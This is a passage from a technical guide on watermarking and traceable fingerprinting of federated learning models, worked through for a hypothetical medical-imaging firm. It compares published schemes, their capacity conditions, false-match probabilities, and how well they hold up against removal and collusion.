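A search for the pattern can miss a compressed checkpoint, so the firm should also look into any unexplained file of around 100 MB. It should repeat the tests whenever it updates the image. An update that changes any measured file also changes the expected measurement, and all ten machines will fail to start until someone corrects the key service's policy. A rushed administrator might get them running again by switching off the check.

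## Embedding a watermark that shows ownership

A hospital can get a readable copy of the firm's model by defeating the locked machine, or by taking part in ordinary federated averaging. Suppose a competitor then sells software that reads the same kinds of scan about equally well. The firm suspects that the software contains its model, but the competitor can reply that it trained its own. Similar performance doesn't settle the matter, because two good models often give similar answers. The firm can instead look for an ownership watermark, a mark that it trained into its model so that every copy would contain it.

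*WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a watermark as a deterrent, because it lets an owner demonstrate that a model is its own. It doesn't stop anyone from copying or running the model. It can deter a hospital only if the hospital knows that the model may be marked, so the firm should mention the mark in the contract but keep the details secret. Finding the mark in a competitor's product would support the firm's claim to the model, but it wouldn't show who leaked it, since all ten hospitals received the same mark. Identifying the leaker would require a different mark for each hospital.

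### Bits hidden in the parameters

An owner can hide a string of bits in the model's parameters. For each bit, the owner picks a secret list of numbers, multiplies each parameter by the matching number and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

Suppose a layer has the parameters 1.0, 0.9 and 1.2, and the firm wants to embed the bits 1 and 0 using the secret lists (1, −2, 1) and (2, 1, −2).

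- The first total is 1.0 − 1.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, which correctly gives 1.
- The second total is 2.0 + 0.9 − 2.4 = 0.5, which also gives 1, but the firm wants 0.

If training raises the third parameter to 1.5, the totals become 0.7 and −0.1, and the parameters now encode 1 and 0. To bring this about, the owner adds a penalty to the error that training reduces. Let $w$ be the parameters, $e_j$ the secret list for bit $j$, and $t_j$ the wanted bit, written as +1 or −1. The penalty is

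$$L_B = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\left(\mu - t_j\,(w \cdot e_j),\ 0\right)$$

The margin $\mu$ keeps the totals away from zero. With $\mu = 0.5$, the total of −0.1 still has a penalty of 0.4, so training keeps lowering the total until it reaches −0.5. A small later change to the parameters is then less likely to flip the bit.

To read the bits, the firm needs the secret lists and white-box access to the suspect model. If the competitor offers only an online service, the firm can't check for this kind of mark until it obtains the model file, perhaps through a court.

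### Trigger sets

The owner can train the model to give prearranged answers to a chosen set of inputs, called a trigger set. To test a suspect product, the owner sends it these inputs through its ordinary service and counts how many of the answers match.

Tekgul and colleagues made 100 trigger images for a ten-class model. Each image was random noise with one of ten patterns on top, and each pattern was assigned to a different class. For the firm, noise with a white triangle in one corner might be labeled "pneumonia". A model trained without the triangle images would not have learned to link the triangle to that label.

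Noise is a sensible trigger for a medical product. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) argues that memorising noise harms a model less than learning wrong answers to meaningful images does. A trigger made from a real scan with a false diagnosis might teach the model to misdiagnose similar patients.

*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a trigger set usually shows only whether the watermark is present, while bits in the parameters can also encode a message. The firm can use the triggers to support a suspicion of theft and the bits to confirm it once it has the model file.

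### How often an unrelated model would match

Some bits will match by luck in any model, so the firm needs to know how many matches are too many for coincidence. In *FedIPR*, Li and colleagues use the binomial formula. The probability that an unrelated model matches at least $m$ of $N$ items is

$$p = \sum_{i=m}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{i} \left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)^{N-i}$$

where $c$ is the number of possible answers. It is 2 for a bit and 5 for a trigger if the model chooses between five diagnoses.

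Suppose the firm embeds 64 bits and accepts at least 56 matches as proof of the mark, allowing for up to eight damaged bits. Of the $2^{64}$ possible strings, 5,130,659,561 differ from the firm's in at most eight places. The probability of a false match is therefore about $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$, or one in 3.6 billion. If the firm tested 1,000 unrelated models, the chance of any false match would still be below one in three million.

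This holds only if the bits are independent. The firm can ensure that by choosing each of the 64 bits separately at random before embedding them, which gives each bit an even chance of matching an unrelated model. If the firm instead chose only eight random bits and repeated each eight times, the secret lists might be so similar that all eight repeats matched or failed together. Seven of the eight groups matching by chance would then be enough, and the probability of a false match would be 9 in 256, or 3.5%.

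The trigger images in *WAFFLE* may have this weakness. *WAFFLE* sets the threshold at 47 matches out of 100 and reports a false-match probability below $2^{-64}$. But an unrelated model might well give the same answer to all ten images that share a pattern. The test would then amount to ten guesses, and five correct guesses would be enough to pass. The chance of that is a fraction of 1%, which is far larger than $2^{-64}$. Giving each trigger its own random label would avoid the problem, but the shared patterns also make these triggers easy to learn.

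A longer watermark can tolerate more damage because an unrelated model is less likely to match most of its bits by chance. The probability of matching 75% of the bits is about 1 in 26,000 for a 64-bit mark, while Li and colleagues calculate about $10^{-24}$ for a 400-bit mark.

### Marking the model at the aggregator

If the owner runs the aggregator, it can embed the mark itself without telling the participants what it is. Embedding it only before training or only after training doesn't work well. When Tekgul and colleagues embedded triggers only before training, the participants' updates gradually weakened their effect. By the last round, the model gave the prearranged answer to about 27% of the triggers on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10, well under the threshold. If the owner waits until the end, a hospital can keep the version from the round before, which has no mark and is almost as good.

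*WAFFLE* therefore repeats the embedding in every round.

1. Before round 1, the aggregator trains the starting model on the trigger set until it gets every trigger right.
2. In each round, it averages the participants' updates in the usual way.
3. It trains the average on the trigger set until enough triggers work again, or for at most 100 passes.
4. It sends the marked model to the participants.

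In tests with 100 participants, the final models gave about 99% of the prearranged answers. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the extra training increased computation by about 3%. The aggregator needs only the average, so the method also works with secure aggregation.

### When the mark ruins the model

Shao and colleagues tried *WAFFLE* on AlexNet, an image network, with batch normalisation added. With ten participants on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.79% to 27.91%, and the accuracy of another network, VGG-16, fell from 89.92% to 21.34%. Tekgul and colleagues had missed the problem because their VGG-16 had no batch normalisation.

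Shao and colleagues give two reasons. First, the aggregator has no real images, so in step 3 it trains on noise alone, and the network starts to get worse at its original task. Second, batch normalisation adds to the problem. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, using running averages collected during training. If real images produce values with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 3 becomes 1. If noise moves the averages to 10 and 4, the same value becomes −1.75, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

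*FedTracker* freezes the batch normalisation layers while the aggregator embeds the triggers. It also keeps the embedding from undoing the participants' training. Suppose their training has moved two parameters by (2, 0), and training on the trigger set would move them by (−1, 3). The −1 would reverse part of the participants' progress, so the aggregator drops it and moves the parameters by (0, 3). With both measures, accuracy stayed within one point of an unmarked model's.

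The firm should take this seriously, because ResNet-50 and similar networks use batch normalisation throughout. Unlike the aggregator in these experiments, the firm owns the scans it used for the original product. It can mix them with the triggers in step 3, which should prevent much of the forgetting.

### Marks from each participant

Drug companies that own a model jointly may not want to rely on an aggregator to prove their rights. *FedIPR* lets each participant embed a mark of its own. Participant $k$ trains on a combined loss:

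$$L_k = L_{D_k}(W) + \alpha_k L_{T_k}(W) + \beta_k L_{B_k,\theta_k}(W)$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the participant's data. The second is the error on its trigger set $T_k$, and the third is the penalty for errors in its bits $B_k$, which depends on its secret lists and their location, $\theta_k$. The participant uses the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ to control how strongly it embeds each kind of mark, and can set either to zero.

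To check a suspect model, the participant reads the bits $\tilde{B}_k$ and counts how many differ from its own. It accepts the match if this number, the Hamming distance $H$, is small enough:

$$H(B_k, \tilde{B}_k) \le \epsilon_W$$

For triggers, the share of wrong answers must likewise not exceed a limit $\epsilon_B$. In the firm's 64-bit example, $\epsilon_W$ would be 8.

All these marks have to fit into one averaged model. Each bit requires one total to be positive or negative, and two participants may need the same parameters to move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues prove that suitable parameter values exist if

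$$K \times N \le M$$

where $K$ participants embed $N$ bits each in $M$ available parameters, provided that the secret lists are linearly independent. Ten participants and 1,000 parameters therefore allow 100 bits each. With only 600 parameters, 600 of the 1,000 bits can fit exactly and about half of the other 400 should match by luck, so the expected match rate is at least 80%.

$M$ is much smaller than the number of parameters in the model, because *FedIPR* uses only the scale parameters of normalisation layers, which multiply each channel after normalisation. The AlexNet in *FedIPR* had 896 of these available, enough for about 90 bits for each of ten participants. ResNet-50 has 26,560 of them among its roughly 25 million parameters, so capacity is unlikely to limit ten hospitals. The condition guarantees only that a solution exists, and training still has to find one that keeps the model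 accurate.

In tests on two image and two text tasks, participants recovered nearly all their bits when the model had room for all the marks, and accuracy fell by at most slightly more than two percentage points. The bits caused most of the loss. With 20 participants on CIFAR-100, embedding 100 bits per participant lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 74.3%, while embedding 100 triggers per participant lowered it only to 76.3%.

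The triggers were more sensitive than the bits to how the federation was run. When only some participants trained in each round, the trigger match rate fell to 62.5% in the worst case, while the bit match rate stayed above 96%. An aggregation rule that limits the influence of unusual updates had a similar effect. A trigger match rate of 62.5% is still far above chance with 100 classes, but it leaves less margin if the watermark is later damaged.

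The scan-reading firm should not use *FedIPR* in this form, because it would give each hospital its own evidence of ownership of a model that only the firm is supposed to own. Shao and colleagues also warn that nobody can easily monitor what participants embed, so one of them could add a harmful trigger.

### When the aggregator sees only ciphertext

An aggregator that handles only encrypted parameters can't train them on triggers in the ordinary way. In *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, the participant that initiates the project embeds the watermark instead. This participant generates a secret key with two parts, one for constructing the trigger images and one for their labels.

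Averaging with everyone else's unmarked updates weakens a mark from one participant. If one of ten equal participants moves a parameter by 0.5 to embed its mark, the average moves by only 0.05. The participant can embed the mark again in every round, and Shao and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which the participant also amplifies its update. The firm could embed the mark itself by joining as an eleventh participant with its original scans.

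Participants can also embed one mark together. In *PPFL-RDSN* (2025), they all use the same secret key to adjust the same few parameters, so their updates reinforce each other. But then every participant has the key, so a thief among them would know which parameters to change.

*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, by Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, divides the key among the participants instead. Each participant embeds its own hidden piece, and a chosen number of them must cooperate to reconstruct the key and check a suspect model. For example, five drug companies could require any three to cooperate, so that a single dishonest member could not verify the mark or use the key to remove it. According to the paper's summary, the mark stayed detectable with many participants and survived several common removal attempts.

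| Who embeds the mark | Who can check it | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aggregator, in every round | The owner | One owner that runs the aggregator | Can ruin a model with batch normalisation |
| Each participant, with its own mark | Each participant separately | Joint owners | Marks compete for space, and nobody can easily inspect them |
| One participant, with its own key | That participant | An aggregator that sees only ciphertext | Averaging dilutes the mark |
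| All participants, with one key | Any participant | Participants who trust each other | One dishonest participant can find the mark |
| All participants, with a divided key | A large enough group | Joint owners who don't trust any one member | Checking needs cooperation |

### Using marks to find free-riders

Li and colleagues also tested whether a missing watermark reveals a free-rider. Their federation had 20 honest participants and two free-riders, one that reused earlier models and one that added noise. The server checked the model each participant returned for that participant's watermark bits. Within about 30 rounds, honest participants' models matched nearly 100% of their bits, while the free-riders' models matched about 50%, as expected by chance.

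A free-rider could probably pass the test by embedding its bits without training on any scans, because the penalty for wrong bits depends only on the parameters and the secret lists. The server also needs each participant's secret lists and individual update, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

### How well marks survive changes

A thief who suspects that a model is marked may try to destroy the mark by fine-tuning the model, pruning the parameters that matter least, or quantising the model, which stores its parameters with fewer digits. The thief may also overwrite the mark by embedding a new one on top of it. Developers also fine-tune, prune and quantise models for ordinary reasons, so a mark has to survive these changes even if the thief doesn't know the mark is there.

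| Change | Mark | Matches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 100 passes, by one of 100 participants | *WAFFLE* triggers, CIFAR-10 | 96% to almost 100% |
| Fine-tuning for 50 passes | *FedIPR* bits in normalisation layers | 100% |
| Fine-tuning for 50 passes | *FedIPR* triggers | Over 90% |
| Pruning of up to 60% | *FedIPR* triggers | Over 90% |
| Quantisation from 32 to 8 bits | *FedTracker* triggers, AlexNet | 84%, unchanged |
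| Quantisation from 32 to 8 bits | *FedTracker* triggers, VGG-16 | 97%, down from 98% |

How well a watermark survives depends heavily on which layers hold its bits. In *FedIPR*, both fine-tuning and pruning badly degraded bits in the convolution layers, which hold the image filters, while bits in the normalisation layers stayed readable.

The triggers did worse against methods that search a model for hidden triggers and retrain it to ignore them. With one attacker among 100 participants, such a method cut the matches for *WAFFLE* on CIFAR-10 from about 100% to between 25% and 35%, but the model lost around ten points of accuracy. Tekgul and colleagues count a removal as failed if the model loses more than five points. By that standard, the attack began to succeed when participants pooled 10% of the training data.

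Tekgul and colleagues consider this unlikely in a federation of many small participants. But in the ten-hospital example, each hospital has about 10% of the data, so one of them might manage it alone. They also dismiss the risk that a thief will train a fresh network on the stolen model's outputs, because they assume the thief has little data, whereas a hospital has plenty. The fresh network wouldn't contain the firm's bits and might not have learned the triggers.

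A thief can also leave the mark in place and filter out images that look like triggers. With a balanced share of the data, one attacker's filter caught 64% of the triggers and wrongly rejected only 0.8% of ordinary images, which left too few triggers to reach the threshold of 47. When participants' data differed, as hospitals' data usually does, the filter wrongly rejected 53% of ordinary images, which would have made the service useless.

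### FLClear's visible marks

*FLClear* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an image as the watermark instead of bits. Each participant chooses an image, such as a logo, and a secret list of numbers with one entry for each class. The participant builds a reversed version of the network, which shares the model's parameters but turns a list of numbers into an image. Training makes the reversed network produce the chosen image when given the secret list or one very close to it, and something else when given other lists. To check a suspect model, the participant reverses it, enters the secret list and looks at the resulting image. This requires white-box access and the normalisation averages that the participant saved for the reversed network.

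Gu and colleagues scored how closely the recovered picture resembled the original, with 1 meaning identical. They used a different network for each set of images.

| Change | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning 40% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning for 20 rounds | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
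| Overwriting for 50 rounds | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Most of these scores are high, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, pruning and quantisation badly damaged the mark while leaving the model about as accurate as before. The firm would have to set its threshold below 0.55 to accept a mark this damaged, and a threshold that low would make forgery easier. The evidence on heavy pruning is also inconsistent. Gu and colleagues report a sharp drop after removing 80% of the parameters, but describe the mark as stable at that level when comparing it with other methods.

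A judge may find a recognisable logo more persuasive than a count of matching bits. It can also hold more information, since a 28×28 greyscale image has room for 784 bits. But the model takes more rounds to train, and the firm would still need a way to calculate how often an unrelated model produces a similar picture.

Gu and colleagues also tried ClearStamp, a similar method designed for a single trainer. After federated averaging, its watermark reached only about 40% accuracy, even with little or no tampering. A watermark designed for ordinary machine learning may therefore not work in a federation.

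### Certified robustness

These experiments cover only the changes that researchers thought to try. A certified watermark comes with a mathematical proof that it survives every change up to a stated size. *FedGMark* (2024) proposes one for federated models that learn from graphs, such as networks of atoms or accounts.

A simple certificate is possible for bits in parameters. If someone changes the parameters by $\Delta$, the total for bit $j$ changes by $\Delta \cdot e_j$, which can't be larger than $\lVert \Delta \rVert \, \lVert e_j \rVert$. The bit therefore can't flip as long as

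$$\lVert \Delta \rVert < \frac{|w \cdot e_j|}{\lVert e_j \rVert}$$

In the earlier example, the second list, (2, 1, −2), has length 3 and the total was −0.1, so no change smaller than 0.033 can flip that bit. A larger margin gives a stronger guarantee. If training continues until the total is −0.5, the limit rises to 0.167.

The guarantee covers parameter changes only up to that size, and fine-tuning can easily exceed it. It also doesn't cover a thief who rearranges the network to give the same outputs with different parameters, or who trains a new network. A firm that buys a "certifiably robust" watermark should ask which changes the proof covers and whether a useful stolen model would stay within them.

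### Tests before release

The firm should run these tests before round 1. It can simulate the federation by dividing its own scans into ten parts. The thresholds below are for a 64-bit mark, and the firm should set them before it sees the results.

| Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Train the model with and without the mark, using the same data and settings | No meaningful loss of accuracy for any diagnosis or type of scanner |
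| Check the mark in every version the aggregator would send | At least 56 matching bits each time, and enough working triggers |
| Convert the model to the format customers will use, and check again | The mark is still there |
| Look for the mark in unrelated models, including some with the same architecture or public starting point | About 32 matching bits, and never 56 |
| Look for 10,000 random marks in the firm's own model | An average of 32 matches, with a standard deviation of about 4 |
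| Fine-tune on one hospital's share of the scans, then on the pooled scans of several | The mark survives, or the model becomes too inaccurate to sell |
| Prune, quantise and overwrite the model, separately and in combination | The same |
| Train a new network on the model's outputs | The firm knows whether any triggers carry over |
| Send the triggers through the finished product | Image preparation doesn't destroy them or reject them as invalid scans |
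| Run the model on thousands of real scans | None of them sets off a trigger's answer by accident |

The fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting tests need a limit on lost accuracy. Five percentage points may suit an experiment on small images, but a competitor selling a cheap product might accept a larger loss, and a hospital might not accept even two. For each change, the firm should plot accuracy against the number of matching watermark bits instead of recording only a pass or fail. If a change removes the mark but lowers accuracy by only one point, the firm needs a longer mark or a larger margin.

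The firm should keep the secret lists and trigger images out of the training code, logs and disk images that it sends to hospitals, and let only a few employees see them. It should also hold back some triggers from every test on outside services, because whoever runs a service can record the images it receives and train a model to answer them differently.

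## Giving each participant a traceable copy

All ten hospitals' copies carry the same ownership watermark, so the firm can't use it to tell which hospital leaked the model. To trace a leak, the firm can embed a different tracing mark, which many papers call a fingerprint, in each hospital's copy and record which hospital received which mark.

A tracing mark identifies which copy leaked but not who leaked it. If an intruder or a dishonest cloud host stole the file, the mark would point to the hospital. The firm would still know whose servers to inspect and where to stop sending new versions.

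### Different copies in one training run

Federated averaging needs participants to start each round from nearly the same parameters, so the copies can differ only slightly. Suppose one parameter is 0.50, and marking changes it to 0.53 for hospital A, 0.47 for B and 0.53 for C. After training on equal numbers of scans, they return 0.59, 0.50 and 0.62. The aggregator can combine these values in two ways:

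- It can average them to get 0.57, then make three new copies and mark each one again. The copies can't drift apart, because they all start from the same average. But that average contains traces of the old marks, which account for 0.01 of the 0.57.
- It can average only the changes, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, and add the result, 0.06, to each copy it sent out. The copies become 0.59, 0.53 and 0.59, so the marks survive. But the copies never merge, and over many rounds they may drift apart.

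### How FedTracker marks and identifies copies

FedTracker, by Shao and colleagues, watermarks the averaged model again in every round. All copies share a trigger set that shows ownership, and each copy also has its own string of bits, hidden in the scale parameters of the deeper normalisation layers.

1. Before training, the aggregator gives each participant $i$ a string of $N$ bits, written as +1 or −1, and a set of random secret lists, $A_i$. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate strings and keeps the best, to make the two most similar strings differ in as many places as possible.
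2. In each round, it averages the updates, embeds the common triggers and makes one copy of the model per participant.
3. In participant $i$'s copy, it adjusts the scale parameters $W$ until the totals $A_iW$ have the signs that the bits require. It stops as soon as the mark is strong enough, to limit the effect on accuracy.
4. It sends each participant its own copy.

To trace a leaked file, the aggregator reads it with every participant's secret lists. Counting matching bits can produce ties, so FedTracker also considers how large the totals are. If $b_{ij}$ is the total for participant $i$'s bit $j$ and $f_{ij}$ is the expected bit, the average score per bit is

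$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min(\delta,\; b_{ij}f_{ij})$$

The cap $\delta$ keeps a few very large totals from dominating the score. Suppose each mark has three bits, $\delta$ is 0.5, and the products $b_{ij}f_{ij}$ are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1 for hospital A and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.6 for hospital B. Both hospitals have two correct bits out of three, but A scores (0.5 + 0.4 − 0.1)/3 = 0.27 and B scores −0.1, so the evidence points to A.

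In tests with 10 to 50 participants and marks of 64 to 512 bits, the highest score always belonged to the right participant. Counting bits usually worked too, but it identified only 23.3% of the copies in a test of ResNet-18 with 30 participants. Tracing also worked after fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting of single copies.

FedTracker did less well in a later test by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Traceable Black-Box Watermarks for Federated Learning*. With ten participants, it traced 87.5% of copies on average across eight settings. On CIFAR-10, it traced only 60% when participants had similar data and 50% when the data differed. The researchers blame interference between marks after averaging. They were comparing their own method with FedTracker, which they may have tuned less carefully than its designers did, but their results suggest that 100% tracing may not carry over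 to the firm's model.

### Why tracing marks need the opposite capacity condition

Ownership marks from $K$ participants with $N$ bits each can share $M$ parameters if $KN \le M$, as in *FedIPR*. For tracing marks, Shao and colleagues want the reverse:

$$KN > M$$

A traceable copy should match one participant's mark and no others. If $KN \le M$, some set of parameters would match every mark perfectly, and every participant would get the top score. If the marks contain more bits than the parameters can jointly hold, a copy that matches all of them may not exist.

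Ten hospitals with 128 bits each have only 1,280 bits in total, so the firm would fail this condition if it used all 26,560 scale parameters of a network like ResNet-50. It could meet the condition by using only 1,000 of those parameters, in the deepest layers, or by giving each hospital more than 2,656 bits.

The condition is weaker protection than it sounds. With 1,000 parameters, one copy could still hold the marks of any seven hospitals, which total 896 bits. However, a copy with room for all ten marks won't necessarily hold them, because the aggregator trains it towards only one. The firm should therefore measure how strongly each copy matches the other nine marks, whether or not the condition holds.

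### Tracing by participation history

*FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023) traces leaks without giving participants different copies. The participants selected for each training cycle, which lasts one or more rounds, embed a mark specific to that cycle. The mark in a stolen model shows which cycle it came from, and a log shows who took part. If several versions leak, the thief must have taken part in every cycle they came from.

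Each participant has its own region of the model, where it hides bits in the signs of parameters. In the first round of a cycle, it replaces the old bits with new ones:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \beta\,(F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}})$$

The bit strings $F_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{old}}$ contain only +1 and −1, so a parameter doesn't change if its bit stays the same. A larger $\beta$ makes the replacement stronger. Even when participants changed the mark every round, about 99% of bits were readable.

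Suppose the firm picks five of its ten hospitals at random for each cycle, and a thief leaks one version from each of $n$ cycles. The thief took one of the five places every time, so each of the nine innocent hospitals had a 4/9 chance of being in the same group. The expected number of innocent hospitals still under suspicion is

$$9 \times \left(\frac{4}{9}\right)^n$$

| Versions leaked | Expected innocent candidates | Chance that at least one remains |
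|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 32% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

Liang and Wang estimate the number of candidates as $10 \times 0.5^n$, which falls below one after four leaks, and conclude that the thief will be caught after four leaks on average. Their formula gives every hospital a 50% chance of being on each list, but the thief is always on the list. After four leaks, there is still about a one-in-three chance that an innocent hospital has the same record as the thief.

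The firm would have to leave half of the ten hospitals out of every cycle, because it can't use its log to rule any of them out if all ten always take part. A thief also has little reason to leak nine versions when the last one is the best. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, point out that a thief may take one good version and never update it. The firm would then be left with five suspects.

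The log has to record both who helped make each version and who received it. If the group changes every round, the model with round 7's mark goes to the participants in round 8.

### Tracing through the model's answers

FedTracker and FedCIP need the stolen model file to trace a leak. If the competitor offers the model only through an online service, the firm needs each participant's copy to respond differently to chosen inputs.

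Xu and colleagues designed TraMark, which gives each participant's copy of the model its own trigger set. In their main tests, the models' task was to classify clothing, objects or animals, and the triggers were handwritten digits. Each copy learned to recognise a different digit, such as 3 or 7. To trace a model, the verifier shows it all the digits and checks which one it recognises best.

TraMark puts the marks only in the 1% of parameters with the smallest absolute values, which probably matter least to the main task. The aggregator averages the other 99% as usual. It keeps each participant's values in the marked 1% separate, so that averaging never mixes the marks, and trains them on that participant's triggers. With ten participants, TraMark traced 99.58% of copies on average and lowered accuracy by 0.54 percentage points compared with federated averaging. But with 50 triggers per participant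 instead of 100, it traced only 54% of copies.

The scan-reading firm would have to change two parts of this design. TraMark starts marking only halfway through training, because a parameter's size is a poor guide to its importance at first. The firm sends out its finished product in round 1, so it should choose the marked parameters from that product and start marking at once. TraMark also needs a separate output for each participant, but the firm's model has only five diagnoses for ten hospitals. Xu and colleagues added outputs to a ten-class model with little loss of accuracy. But a hospital that noticed outputs with no matching diagnosis could delete them, which would also remove the marks that used them.

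*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces copies of a language model by giving each participant's copy a different secret word. A language model turns each word or part of a word in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The server trains one embedding so that its presence makes the model give a preset answer. The server then replaces a different word's embedding with this one in each participant's copy. The secret word might be "lantern" in one company's copy and "gravel" in another's.

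This takes little computation, because the server trains the embedding once for all participants. In Llama-2-7B, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. Participants usually fine-tune small add-ons and leave the embeddings alone, so their training doesn't erase the mark. In tests with ten participants, the right word produced the preset answer at least 95% of the time on every task, and accuracy usually fell by no more than one or two points.

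Zhao and colleagues assume that participants don't know about the mark and don't work together. If the federation starts from a public model, as many do, a single suspicious participant could compare its embeddings with the public ones and restore the one that has changed. EmbTracker is therefore safer if the starting model is secret, although two participants could still find the changed words by comparing their copies.

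### When participants combine their copies

In collusion, several participants combine their copies to hide where a leaked model came from. The simplest method is to average the parameters, which takes no training data and very little computing. One organisation could do this alone if it joined the federation under two names.

Averaging copies predictably weakens the bits in their parameters. If a bit's total is 0.5 in hospital A's copy and −0.7 in B's, the average is −0.1, which is negative, so A's bit flips. Shao and colleagues did not test FedTracker against averaging. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González designed parameter marks to withstand averaging by giving each participant a secret direction at right angles to all the others. When $c$ colluders average their copies, the result should have an alignment of about $1/\sqrt{c}$ with each colluder's direction (0.71 for two colluders, 0.41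 for six) and about zero with everyone else's. With an accusation threshold of 0.11, they identified every colluder in 500 random groups of six, even after the colluders pruned the merged model.

Marks in a model's answers are more fragile, because it is hard to predict how an averaged network will respond to a trigger. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used a simple method to train 100 marked copies of a small digit classifier. They traced every participant who acted alone and leaked an unchanged copy. When two participants averaged their copies, they identified neither participant in 497 of 500 trials. The copies had probably memorised the triggers with very few neurons, and averaging destroyed the effect of those neurons.

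Randomly switching off neurons during marking spread the memory of the mark more widely through the network, and tracing then identified at least one colluder in every trial. But this didn't work in larger networks (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026, *BlackCATT*).

TraMark's copies differ only in the marked parameters, so two hospitals can find many of those parameters by subtracting one copy from the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving participants more individualized models.

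### Tardos codes and BlackCATT

BlackCATT is designed to withstand collusion between participants. All copies share one trigger set, but each copy learns its own list of answers. The lists are Tardos codes, a general method for tracing pirated copies. For each trigger, the owner secretly chooses a probability for every possible answer, then draws each participant's answer at random using those probabilities. For one trigger, one copy in ten might learn the answer "pneumonia" and six in ten might learn "healthy".

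These codes rely on the marking assumption that a merged copy's output on each trigger will match the output of at least one colluder's copy. The colluders can choose which output to use, but over many triggers, at least one of their copies should match the merged model more often than an innocent participant's copy would by chance.

The tracer gives more weight to matches on rare answers. If the suspect model's answer had probability $p$, each participant's score changes by

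$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \text{ for a match}, \qquad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \text{ for a mismatch}$$

For an answer with probability 0.1, a match adds 3 to a participant's score and a mismatch subtracts one third. An innocent participant matches one time in ten, so the expected change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. A sole leaker with a perfect mark gains 3 on each such answer, and a colluder who matches half the time gains 1.33 on average. For an answer with probability 0.5, a match adds only 1, since half the participants share it.

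A neural network can break the marking assumption by giving an answer that none of the colluders was assigned. BlackCATT trains the copies to avoid this. While it marks participant $j$'s copy, with parameters $\theta_j$, the aggregator also averages that copy with those of a few others, $m$, and trains on the error

$$L_j = \ell(\theta_j, y_j) + \lambda \sum_m \min\left(\ell\left(\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}, y_j\right),\; \ell\left(\tfrac{\theta_j+\theta_m}{2}, y_m\right)\right)$$

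The first term is large when the copy fails to give its own answers, $y_j$. The second is small when the average gives the answers of either member of the pair. The aggregator also alters the trigger images slightly in each round so that small differences between copies are enough to separate them.

BlackCATT adds only the average change to each copy, so each copy keeps its mark from round to round. In ResNet-18, which uses batch normalisation, the copies drifted apart and training suffered. A variant reduces this drift by training the copies to give similar outputs for a few hundred ordinary pictures. The pictures needn't resemble the main task's data, and even paintings worked. The scan-reading firm could use its own scans.

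The table shows how often tracing caught none of the colluders in a federation of 20. Training lasted 1,500 rounds, and the tracer used the final trigger images.

| Model and leaked version | Accuracy of that version | Two colluders missed | Five colluders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, round 250 | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, round 500 | 87.5% | 20% | 94% |
| VGG-16, round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
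| ResNet-18, round 250 | 68.9% | 72% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, round 500 | 69.4% | 0% | 39% |
| ResNet-18, round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

BlackCATT works well against two colluders late in training. But tracing always failed on a VGG-16 from round 250, which was only about one point less accurate than the final model. The firm has even more to lose from early leaks, so it should mark its starting model thoroughly before any hospital receives it. It should also keep every version of the trigger images, because using those from round 250 reduced how often tracing missed two ResNet-18 colluders from 72% to 8%.

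Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and every participant had similar data. Data usually differs between hospitals, which may make it harder to keep the copies similar.

### Traffic, trust and encrypted updates

Separate copies needn't increase traffic, because the firm already sends ten 100 MB files in each round, and ten different files take up the same space. Marking the copies is also quick. On CIFAR-10, TraMark took 6.85 seconds per round for ten participants and FedTracker took 3.63. These times grow with the number of participants but are short compared with the time hospitals spend training. The firm has to keep the secret marks and delivery records for years, because a leak may surface long after training ends.

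Trust in the aggregator is harder to arrange because it knows every mark. An insider there could remove the marks from a copy and sell it, or frame a hospital by leaking a copy with that hospital's mark. This matters especially in a consortium whose leading participant runs the aggregator, since that participant could trace everyone else's leaks and hide its own.

Giving each hospital a different copy also removes a safeguard for the hospitals. When all ten are supposed to receive the same file, they can check that they did by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Traceable copies will always have different checksums, so this check no longer works. A dishonest aggregator could then send nine hospitals models that produce almost no update, so that even a securely aggregated sum would reveal the tenth hospital's update.

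How well each method works with hidden updates depends on what the aggregator has to read.

| Method | What the firm needs to trace a leak | Works if the aggregator sees only the sum of updates? | Works if it sees only ciphertext? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedTracker | The stolen file | Yes | No |
| FedCIP | Files from several leaked cycles | Yes | Yes |
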